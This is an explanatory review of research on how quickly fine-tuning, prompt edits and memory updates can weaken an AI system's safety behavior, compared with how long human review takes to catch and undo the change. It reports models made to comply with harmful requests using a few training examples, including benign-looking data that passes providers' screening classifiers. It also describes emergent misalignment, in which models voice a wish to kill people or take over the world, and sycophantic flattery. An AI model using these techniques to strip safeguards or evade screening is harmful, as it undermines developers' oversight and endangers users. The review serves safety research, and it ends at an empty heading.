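# How fast small updates can change an AI system's values, and whether human review can keep up

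## What are the two speeds being compared?

The first speed is how fast changes to an AI system after its release alter its behavior where safety is at stake, such as whether it refuses to help with a crime or stays within what its user has authorized. The second is how fast people notice a harmful change, decide what to do about it and undo it. What a large language model writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on the text it is given when it answers. Developers test a model before they release it, but both the weights and the text can change afterward, so the test results may no longer describe how the model behaves.

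### How behavior changes after release

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for updating language models, divides the original training into three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast amount of text. It learns grammar and general knowledge this way, but at this stage it only continues text and does not follow instructions. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of examples, usually instructions paired with good responses. Alignment then uses human feedback to bring its answers closer to what people want. The model learns to refuse harmful requests mostly in the later stages.

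All three stages consist of many repetitions of one operation, the training step. According to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, the system processes a batch of examples, compares the model's predictions with the right answers, adds up the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. A multiplier called the learning rate controls how far each weight moves, so a single step can make a small or large change. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses to use as examples, a reward signal scores them, and the adjustment makes high-scoring responses more likely. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, which developers can test, release or return to later.

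Updating a released model's weights is the most thorough way to change it, and some companies now do this continually. The software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours.

A developer can also change an assistant without training by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), which uses synthetic accounts to test updates to a personal health assistant, describes revisions that look like conveniences, such as telling the assistant to take more initiative, repeat fewer requests for confirmation, and write shorter reports of finished work. Once adopted, these instructions apply to every later task and may also change how the assistant treats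 a request from an outside sender.

A long conversation can also change a model's behavior, because the model produces each answer from the text of all the earlier turns. But the weights stay the same and the next conversation starts fresh, so a conversation does not count as an update, which is any change that alters a deployed system's later behavior.

Persistent memory removes that limit. The system stores notes in one session and reads them in later ones, with its weights unchanged. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning for agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools) as using experience to update the model's weights, state stored outside the model, or both. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent built on the model Mistral Large, with frozen weights and a memory of past verdicts and corrections, succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a version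 with a fixed reference library. That result concerns competence, not safety, but it shows that behavior can change a lot without any change to the weights.

No one has to write the notes by hand, either. In April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a background process that curates memories from a user's chat history. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a similar scheduled process called "dreaming", which goes through an agent's past sessions and reorganizes the agent's memory between sessions. Developers can let it change the memory automatically or review the changes first.

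The routes differ in how quickly they work and how well they keep working over time. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared prompt-based methods with supervised and reinforcement learning on a series of changing tasks. The prompt-based methods adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later ones.

### Why researchers measure behavior when they speak of values

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, found that researchers use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. It proposes defining a goal as what a value leads to in a given context, and a preference as a priority among options. Nobody can yet read any of the three reliably from a model's weights, so experiments record what the model does.

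The most common measure is the attack success rate. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of harmful test requests that a model answers unsafely, as judged by a second language model. A model that gives unsafe answers to 15 of 300 harmful requests has a rate of 5%. The measure is easy to repeat after every update, which makes it useful for tracking how fast a model changes, but it covers only responses to harmful requests.

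Researchers use open-ended material to see what a model does unprompted. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) had each model complete 240 unfinished sentences three times, and had another model score the completions from 0 to 10. One sentence began with a betrayal of trust and left the speaker's reaction open. When a model had been fine-tuned on secure computer code, its speaker ended the friendship; when the same model had been fine-tuned on insecure code instead, it wrote a scene of armed revenge. Scores like these are rougher than a count of refusals. Two judge models agreed only moderately on a sample of 100 completions, so small differences in score deserve some caution.

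A model's own account of its values cannot replace a test of its behavior, though asking for one would be simpler. Economists have long distinguished stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which show in their choices, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. The two can differ widely. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well a model's description of itself predicts what it does. A model's answers about itself scored 0.24 as a predictor of its behavior, while other models' answers about *themselves* scored 0.35 as a predictor of that same behavior. The answers seem to reflect how AI systems behave in general and very little about the particular model.

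A changed test result is limited evidence about a model's goals. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that the same compliant answer can come from a stable value, a rule of thumb tied to signs of being tested, a narrow refusal mechanism, a shortcut to reward, or deliberate deception. A refusal can therefore disappear because one mechanism failed while everything else stayed in place; Guo and colleagues found that an internal refusal signal survived in models that had stopped refusing. Differences in response length can also distort measurements. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models at first seemed to recover almost at once when trained on a few good examples, but much of the effect came from such differences. *STONIC* (2026), a study of how to profile models' values, limits its claims to behavior under a particular way of asking.

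The opposite error is also possible. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a capable system with bad objectives may behave well because good behavior serves them. The two errors have different weight in a comparison of speeds. When refusals collapse, harmful answers reach users and someone has to stop them, even if the system's goals haven't changed. But if goals shift while behavior looks the same, the harmful change begins before any behavioral test can detect it, so measured speeds of change are too low.

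### Examples, steps, interactions and hours

Studies of how fast behavior changes report their results in different units, which do not convert into one another at a fixed rate. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples, going through them five times in batches of 20, for a total of 25 training steps. Schreiber and Goldstein went through 5,400 examples once in batches of 128, for a total of 43 steps. The second run had less than twice as many steps as the first but used 54 times as many different examples. Learning rates also differ between experiments, so even two steps on batches of the same size may not change a model by the same amount.

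Neither count measures elapsed time, which depends on the hardware, the size of the model and, where a system learns from its users, how quickly usable interactions arrive. If a harmful shift took 100 interactions, a service that handled 1,000 an hour would collect them in six minutes, while a personal assistant that handled five a day would need 20 days. Training, any tests and the release of the new version would take more time. Jackson and colleagues describe the five hours at Cursor as covering the whole cycle of collecting billions of tokens of interactions with the current checkpoint, turning them into reward signals, adjusting the weights, running the tests and deploying the result.

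Human review runs on calendar time. For example, an evaluation takes a certain number of days, and a board meets once a month. The speed of value change must also be expressed in hours or days to be compared with the speed of review. Findings expressed in examples or steps measure only how much training it takes to do damage. The comparison also requires knowing how much training a particular system gets per day and how soon the result reaches its users.

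### Correction time

The second speed has parts of its own. Correction time runs from a harmful change to its removal:

correction time = detection + decision + repair + rollout

Detection includes the wait for the next check and the check itself. Decision is the time people need to work out whether the finding is real, how serious it is and what to do. Repair means preparing a safer version, which may be an earlier checkpoint, retrained weights, an edited system prompt or a cleaned memory. Rollout ends when the repaired version has replaced the harmful one everywhere it was running.

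A well-documented case shows the parts in sequence. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, 2025 and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage for two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear. The company decided what to do within hours. Late that night it changed the system prompt to soften the effect, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version. The rollback was quick because that version still existed. It took about 24 hours, mostly to keep the service stable. The full correction took four to five days, and detection was the longest part.

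Detection and decision are harder to separate than the formula implies. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because its formal evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. The testers' warning did not shorten correction time because the company did not act on it.

Repairing memory can require changes in more places. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users who want to remove a remembered fact to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first mentioned it, and any other source that holds it, such as a file or connected app. It also says deletions can take time to propagate.

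### An assistant updated nightly and reviewed monthly

A personal assistant might learn from each day's use and go live in a new version every morning. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) describes a similar system, which trains on a person's computer activity continuously in the background or overnight. If reviewers test the assistant once a month, they examine about one in every 30 versions.

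Suppose an AI system is updated every night. Its attack success rate was 2% at the last review, and its developers have set 10% as the harmful level. Starting the next night, each update raises the rate slightly. The reviewers return after 30 days, notice the rise, and take a week to test the system and decide what to do. Repair and rollout take a day each. The correction time, counted from the first update that raised the rate, is 39 days, and the nightly updates continue throughout.

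If each update adds 0.2 percentage points, the rate reaches 10% on day 40, and the correction is complete one day earlier. At 0.25 points, the rate reaches 10% on day 32, while the reviewers are still deliberating. At 0.5 points, it reaches 10% on day 16, two weeks before anyone looks. All three assistants produced the same number of versions, so that number alone doesn't determine whether review can keep up. Thirty updates that leave safety behavior unchanged, or improve it, are no threat at any speed. Drift may also be random, up one night and down the next, and end near where it began.

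The question is whether behavior crosses a harmful level, fixed in advance, before correction is complete. The answer depends on where people set the level, and for some behaviors the level is a single event. For example, if an assistant sends one private medical message to a stranger, no later version can undo that.

The answer also depends on whether the change is gradual or sudden. Slow drift can leave time for a correction between the first bad update and the crossing. If the imagined assistant instead jumps from 2% to 40% on the third night, the harmful update itself causes the crossing, and any later review comes too late to prevent it. Only a gate, a check that the update must pass before it reaches users, could do that. Without one, the bad version or its successors stay in use for another 36 days.

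## How few training examples can weaken a model's safety behavior?

In experiments, researchers have used ten training examples to produce a much larger jump than the imagined assistant's rise from 2% to 40% in one night. The examples do not have to contain anything harmful.

Most later work starts from an experiment by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two models on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which outsiders could train only through the company's paid service, and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, a seven-billion-weight model that anyone can download. They then sent each model 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst score rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50% for Llama.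 With 100 examples, the shares were 91.8% and 80%. This measure is fairly strict, since many attack success rates count any unsafe answer.

Training data without harmful text can also weaken safety behavior. In another test in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, ten examples with no toxic content, written to make the model prioritize obedience, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 0% to 87.3%. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of the examples. Ordinary data had a smaller effect. One pass of training on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama.

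*Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the harmful version on eight open models from five organizations. Before this training, the models broke safety rules on 0% to 25.5% of test questions; after training on 100 harmful examples, they did so on 98% to 99.5%. The test questions came from three categories of harm that the training examples did not cover. Llama-2-13B-Chat, which Meta had trained on about 100,000 safety examples, reached 93% after 50 harmful ones. After 100, its average score on six tests of general ability had fallen only from 55.8 to 55.1, so a user asking ordinary questions would have had little reason to suspect a change.

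### What harmless examples do

Harmless data did moderate damage in the 2023 results, but Guo and colleagues found much more damage with much less data. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (from the Chinese company Alibaba), both as released and after training on 256 or 10,000 additional safety examples, which brought the attack success rate to 0%. They then fine-tuned each version on Alpaca, once with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, and once with LoRA. LoRA needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The table gives the attack success rates after fine-tuning, in percent, averaged over two runs.

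| Model | Before | Full, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 21.2 |
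| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

With full fine-tuning, nearly all the damage comes early. Runs on 100 examples left the models about as unsafe as runs on 5,000, which had 50 times as many training steps. The additional safety training helped Llama somewhat at 10,000 examples and did not help Qwen. The results were very different with LoRA at 100 examples, where the two released models became slightly safer. At 5,000 examples, LoRA did much of the damage to Llama that full fine-tuning did, and some of the damage to Qwen.

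A general loss of ability can't account for the effect of full fine-tuning on Qwen, whose attack success rate went from 0% to 72.4% while it lost only three points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It could help explain the result for the corresponding Llama version, which reached 85.7% but fell from 66.5 to 52.5 on MMLU. Few developers would release a model that had lost so much ability.

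The choice of safety test matters more. On StrongReject, a different set of harmful requests, Llama as released behaved safely only 44.8% of the time. The version trained on 10,000 additional safety examples did so 90.5% of the time, but fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples lowered that to 47%. Fine-tuning therefore erased nearly all the benefit of the additional safety training on this test, while on the main test it left the same model far less safe than the one Meta released.

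In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that how much LoRA training on harmless examples weakens a model's refusals depends heavily on the kind of example. They had a language model score answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). After training on 1,000 ordinary harmless examples, three small models averaged between 1.00 and 1.13 on one standard set of requests, close to a refusal every time. When the 1,000 examples were instead harmless questions that the model had tended to refuse before training, paired with ordinary answers, the averages were between 2.08 and 2.82. Training on openly harmful data produced averages above 4.5.

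The researchers propose that both kinds of data train the same change, from refusing to answering, and that this change can spread from harmless questions to harmful ones. It spreads only if the model has to change a lot and the training questions have no superficial feature that could confine the change to them. In one comparison, the model initially refused questions from two training sets about equally often (91% and 94% of the time), but the attack success rate after training was 69% for the set without such a feature and 5% for the set with one. The researchers ran each condition only once, so small differences in these figures may be due to chance, but a gap this wide probably isn't.

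Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful when the answer contains no standard refusal phrase. One of their models reached 94% by that count, but its average harm score was 2.47 out of 5, so many of the answers that were not refusals gave little real help. Guo and colleagues' 85.7% is the share of answers judged unsafe, so it can't be compared directly with the 94%.

For a system that learns from mixed traffic, the number of troublesome examples may matter more than their share. When they made up a tenth of a 1,000-example training set, the attack success rate was only 11%, and most of the rise came after their share passed 70%. But when the researchers kept 1,000 troublesome examples and added up to 2,000 ordinary ones, the rate stayed at 79% or higher in every mix but one. Ordinary use would not have exposed the problem, since a model trained on the troublesome set refused 3.5%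 of everyday instructions, up from 3% before that training.

Other researchers find less damage. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models with LoRA on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests after each of five passes through the data. Safety generally got worse in the first two passes and then improved. Both models with eight billion weights ended about as safe as they started, and only the smallest model was less safe on average. The researchers also found an error that inflates measurements of the damage. Models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

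Even the same harmless dataset can give opposite results. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in two models after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Wang and colleagues also used LoRA to train another small model on 1,000 GSM8K problems, and measured an attack success rate of 3%. A developer therefore cannot assume the next update is safe just because the data is harmless or an earlier run went well. The timing of the test also matters, because if safety dips and then recovers during training, a company that releases intermediate checkpoints may release one saved during the dip.

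### Why so little training is enough

Each token of an answer depends on the ones before it, so an answer that opens with "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training takes advantage of this by changing mainly the first few tokens of an answer. In their tests, a Llama-2 model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When they forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", without changing its weights, the share fell to 2.1%. They also compared the probabilities that models with and without safety training gave to each token of a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

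Training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write sample refusals do not begin with half a harmful answer and then break off. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so the reward signal can't teach it to recover from one.

Fine-tuning on harmful answers acts directly on this weak point. The safety-trained model assigns a very low probability to the opening words of those answers, so its error and the resulting adjustment are largest on those words. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The 2024 paper suggests that the same weakness explains the damage from harmless data, but its step-by step measurements cover only harmful data. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models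 as safe mostly in their first tokens, but it takes this claim from the 2024 paper.

Another explanation involves each training example's gradient, the direction in which the weights should move to reduce the error on that example. Some harmless examples may have gradients that point against the directions that maintain refusals, so that learning from them undoes safety training. If these examples caused the collapse, a developer could remove them and keep the model safe.

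Guo and colleagues tested that prediction by comparing 100 random Alpaca examples with the 100 whose gradients conflicted least with safety, as ranked by two different methods. The random examples produced attack success rates of 63% to 83% in the three versions of Llama. The examples chosen by the first method produced rates of 53% to 55%, and those chosen by the second produced 62% to 71%. In one version, the second method's examples produced a higher rate than the random ones. Conflict can make the loss of safety worse, but safety collapsed even when conflict was lowest, so filtering out the most conflicting examples would not have kept any of these models safe.

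Their own explanation is that a model recognizes harm in one part of its computation and turns that recognition into a refusal through a narrow route near the output. Fine-tuning disturbs the route and leaves the recognition in place. The argument starts from a measure of sensitivity called Fisher information. If training moves the weights a small distance α in some direction, the model's behavior changes by roughly

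½ λ α²

where λ is the sensitivity in that direction. A large λ means that a tiny movement has a large effect. For refusals, a single direction in each part of the network accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity on average, compared with 27% for answering science questions. Refusal therefore depends on fewer directions. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the highest λ for refusals had grown 11.2-fold in one component of the last layer, while the corresponding figure for science questions was 1.2. This shows where the network changed. It does not show that the change caused the loss of refusals, because the researchers measured it after the damage.

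The researchers next used a technique called the logit lens to examine what the network computes when it processes a harmful request. The technique converts the internal state after each layer into scores for possible next words, as though the model had to answer at that point. At each layer, the researchers subtracted the highest score for any compliance word from the highest score for any refusal word. In the safety-trained model, the difference became positive toward the final layers, and the model refused. In the fine-tuned model, refusal scores still rose from layer to layer, but compliance scores rose earlier and went higher, so the difference never became positive.

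The logit lens only observes a model's internal states, so the study also used activation patching, which copies the state at one layer of a model into another model processing the same request. Copying the last layer's state from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the difference in favor of refusal, and copying in the other direction removed the refusal. A large effect is unsurprising at the last layer, because a model turns that state directly into the next word, so replacing it is nearly the same as replacing the answer. Copying from earlier layers had a weaker effect, which is more informative because it shows that the fine-tuned model's late layers overrode much of the state copied from the safety-trained model.

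Other evidence fits this account. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that audio models also kept detecting harm after they had stopped refusing. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with very few safety examples, which would be surprising if the model could no longer recognize harm. The account also fits with the idea of shallow alignment, since all these readings concern the first word of the answer. Neither is settled, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other candidates, such as a tendency of models to revert toward their pre-trained state, because pre-training involved far more data than safety training did.

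### Training time and cost

The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, and the one on Llama took five training steps. Yang and colleagues needed at most one hour on one graphics processor (GPU) to train on 100 examples. Their smaller models processed each example 25 times, for a total of 2,500 examples counting repeats. Counted the same way, Guo and colleagues' models processed 500 examples, and Wang and colleagues' main runs processed 1,200. At Yang and colleagues' pace, and with examples of similar length, these would take about 12 minutes and about half an hour, respectively.

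A single GPU could repeat Guo and colleagues' training run roughly 500 times in the four to five days OpenAI took to correct the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Frontier models have many more weights, so each training step takes more computation, but their developers also have many more processors. Training time is therefore unlikely to delay a harmful change much. How often a developer trains and how soon it releases the result will matter more.

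### From small open models to deployed systems

Nearly all of these figures come from models with 13 billion weights or fewer. Guo and colleagues say they do not know whether their results hold for the largest models, or for models made safe by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They did test one other method, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. A Llama model they had made safe this way went from 0% to 67% after training on 100 harmless examples, so the fragility is not limited to one way of teaching refusals.

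Results for commercial models are fewer and milder. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on ordinary data. The model refused more often than the open models, but some of its answers became more toxic, including a death threat against people who vote. Counting refusals would not reveal this. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an automated auditor found harmful answers in 7.33% of cases for a model trained on 1,000 Alpaca examples, against 5.33% for the original. The increase was small, and the auditor judged the model safe.

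None of these experiments fine-tuned a frontier model from 2026, and the newest commercial models for which they describe customer training are GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It is unclear whether 100 harmless examples would do similar damage to a current flagship model, and outsiders would find it hard to check because logit-lens and patching tests require access to a model's internal states. For customer training, the LoRA columns of the table are the better guide because, according to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), commercial services typically use LoRA or something similar. They also do not repeat the original safety training afterward, according to the same paper. A developer that updates its own model can choose full fine-tuning, so the more alarming columns for that method are still relevant.

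The tests are also narrow. They measure whether a model answers harmful requests, and hardly any check whether an agent stays within its authorization or reports its work honestly. A model might stop refusing harmful requests but keep those other habits, or the reverse. Detecting emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow training on a narrow kind of bad example, requires different tests.

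Commercial services have tightened their screening since 2023, when OpenAI's service accepted all 100 of Qi and colleagues' openly harmful examples, although GPT-4 classified every one as harmful. By 2025, providers ran classifiers over customers' data before training and rejected datasets with too much harmful content, according to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025). OpenAI rejected a whole job over a single flagged example and also audited the model's safety after training, according to *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025).

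This screening makes the cheap attacks of 2023 harder, but it does little to stop attacks that use harmless data. A standard safety classifier flagged none of Wang and colleagues' troublesome examples, compared with 0.6% of ordinary Alpaca data. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) finds the same weakness in training on preferences between answers, which commercial services also offer, and calls for testing behavior after fine-tuning. These tests are needed after every update, even when the data passed screening.

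## How soon does broad misbehavior appear in narrow training?

Jan Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the model's answers to unrelated questions then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world.

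*Follow the Gradient* (2026), which looks for the cause in individual training examples, reports that two comparison models did not change in this way. One was trained on secure code and the other on insecure code presented as teaching material. Insecure code alone is therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the context in which the model supplies it seems to matter too.

A refusal test can miss broad misalignment almost entirely. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment, the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code still refused 98.1% of the harmful requests in StrongReject, compared with 99.0% for a version trained on secure code. But 7.5% of its answers to eight innocent questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for the secure-code version.

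### Where in the run it begins

In early work on timing, Turner and colleagues (2025) found a sudden change when they trained a model with the smallest form of LoRA, which adds a single trainable direction. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the model learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps, although *An Emergent Mirage* later found no internal transition that consistently coincided with the change in behavior. Arnold and Lörch (2025) divided the total change in behavior into separate aspects. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, they found that alignment made up only about 3% of the change and deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. If this holds generally, a model's style and persona will change before it behaves badly.

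The most detailed timing comes from Schreiber and Goldstein's own experiment. They trained 12 open models, from 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and trained a second copy of each on secure code. They repeated nearly every run with a different random seed, the number that determines chance elements such as the order of the examples. They counted a model as misaligned if the insecure copy scored significantly worse than the secure copy on their 240 unfinished sentences. This comparison controls for damage that any fine-tuning might do.

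Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were misaligned with both seeds. On the ten-point scale, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 and 4.4 points worse than its secure copy, and Qwen3-235B scored 1.0 and 1.2 points worse than its own. Three other models were misaligned with one seed, and six showed no effect with either. The last model had results for only one seed, which showed no effect.

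The researchers saved checkpoints during training and looked for the latest one at which the insecure copy was not significantly worse. They also measured how much of the intended task, writing insecure code, the model had learned by then. The table covers the seven runs that ended in misalignment. The number of examples is the training step multiplied by the batch size of 128. "Base" models have had only pre-training.

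| Model | Seed | Last safe step | Examples seen | Task learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | First | 8 | 1,024 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Second | 8 | 1,024 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | First | 24 | 3,072 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | Second | 12 | 1,536 | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Second | 28 | 3,584 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Second | 32 | 4,096 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Second | 36 | 4,608 | 98.5% |

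On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by the last safe checkpoint. In five of the seven runs, a developer could have stopped there with a model that had learned at least 90% of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training too long and that early stopping can prevent it.

These step numbers are approximate. The paper says checkpoints were five steps apart, but every safe step it lists for these runs is a multiple of four. A checkpoint counted as safe if 720 completions from each copy showed no significant difference, so a small change could have begun earlier. The search also ran backward from the end of training, so a safe checkpoint at step 24 does not guarantee that the model was safe at step 16.

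Stopping early may also hide some of the change without preventing it. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave clean results under ordinary conditions, but when system prompts encouraged malicious behavior or mentioned insecure code, 43% to 48% of its completions were misaligned. That was close to the fully trained model's 52% to 53% and about double the secure copy's 21% to 27%. Early stopping worked better for DeepSeek-V3.1. When the system prompt told it to be evil, the early-stopped version gave misaligned completions 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the secure copy and 74% for the fully trained model.

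GPT-4o is not in the table because OpenAI's fine-tuning service returned only the finished model, without intermediate checkpoints. Schreiber and Goldstein tried to imitate checkpoints by training on the data in portions, but small portions produced no measurable change and large ones skipped over the transition. They instead trained GPT-4o with 3% of the default learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

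### Data closer to the harm being tested

The margin nearly disappeared when Schreiber and Goldstein trained the same 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, including the smallest. Eleven had their last safe checkpoint between steps 1 and 4, or after 128 to 512 examples if the batches were the same size. The other model had no safe checkpoint. Early stopping could not preserve 90% of the learning in any model, as measured here by the fall in training error.

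They attribute the difference to overlap between the training data and the test. Many of the test's unfinished sentences concern harm. Bad medical advice is itself a way of harming people, while insecure code is only loosely related to those sentences. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found the same relation for individual questions. The closer a test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation, the more malicious the answers became after training. The rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

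In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that, in most of their runs, broad misalignment grew as the error on the training examples fell. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that learned the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no meaningful case of this.

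This result limits what early stopping can achieve, though it doesn't contradict the results for insecure code. Financial advice is close to some standard test questions, one of which asks for ways to make money quickly. The studies also measured learning differently. Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether the model could write insecure code, a skill it can almost finish learning while the training error is still falling. Together, the two studies suggest that a developer can separate the task from the side effect when the two have little in common, but can hardly do so when the task itself is harmful advice.

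Even in the code experiment, some misbehavior appeared much earlier. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, 13 combinations of model and seed got worse, compared with seven on the unfinished sentences. In 11 of the 13, early stopping could prevent the decline with little loss in task performance. In one of the other two, the decline began at about step 3, when the model had learned only 5.9% of the task. So how soon misbehavior appears depends on which behavior the developer tests.

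How quickly misalignment appears also depends on the training method. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad answers. In the two runs whose progress they plot, supervised training on bad answers misaligned a model in substantially fewer steps than reinforcement learning did. This is somewhat reassuring for systems that learn from rewards, but two runs are thin evidence. They also saw GPT-4o become mildly incoherent and misaligned after only 5 to 10 steps of supervised training on harmless human-written text.

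### Whether anything announces it

Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) proposed hallucination, the invention of facts, as a warning sign that could appear while a model is still behaving well. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and mathematical data, each in a correct, a mildly bad and a strongly bad version. Every two training steps, another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination and for malice.

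With bad medical data, hallucination rose from step 2, while malice began at steps 14 to 16, about 3% to 4% of the way through training. By step 20, the malice score had reached 31 in the mild version and 47 in the strong one. Park and colleagues report that hallucination led malice by 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps, but their own onsets are only 12 to 14 steps apart, or six to seven checkpoints. The longer lead may refer to another feature of the curves, such as their peaks. Either way, the warning came early enough for an automatic test to stop the run, but hardly early enough for people to meet and decide whether to stop it.

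The signal also produces false alarms. In the math runs, hallucination scores passed 60 while malice stayed close to zero. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that hallucination increases after any fine-tuning, harmless or malicious, and they subtracted the score of a model trained on secure code to isolate the effect of bad data. A developer who stopped at every rise would stop many harmless runs. A rise is more useful as a reason to run further tests, but only if the developer knows how much hallucination an ordinary update causes. Park and colleagues tested one small model with LoRA and did not try to intervene when the warning appeared.

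Arnold and Lörch proposed using the size of the gradient during training as a signal. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, they found that it peaked well before behavior changed. The training error, which developers already watch, is a poor guide. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used it to look for dangerous checkpoints, meaning those with more than 6% misaligned answers, and missed 47% of them.

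Their own monitor missed only 1.8%. It tracks a model's internal activity along seven directions, including honesty and power-seeking, and uses the movement to predict the share of misaligned answers. But it gave little advance notice, with an average lead of 0.4 training steps. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behavior crossed the 6% line in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterward in four. Because the monitor takes less work than a full test, it can help decide which checkpoints need one. Monitoring changes in the weights might serve the same purpose.

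Checkpoints spaced too far apart can also miss early warning signs. Nghiem and colleagues measured every ten steps, which was often enough to follow the internal movement under LoRA, where it built up over roughly 60 steps. Under full fine-tuning, the movement had already leveled off by step 10, their first measurement after training began. Most of the timing evidence comes from LoRA, and full fine-tuning may leave much less time between the first sign and the completed change.

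### Minutes of training, many chances to test

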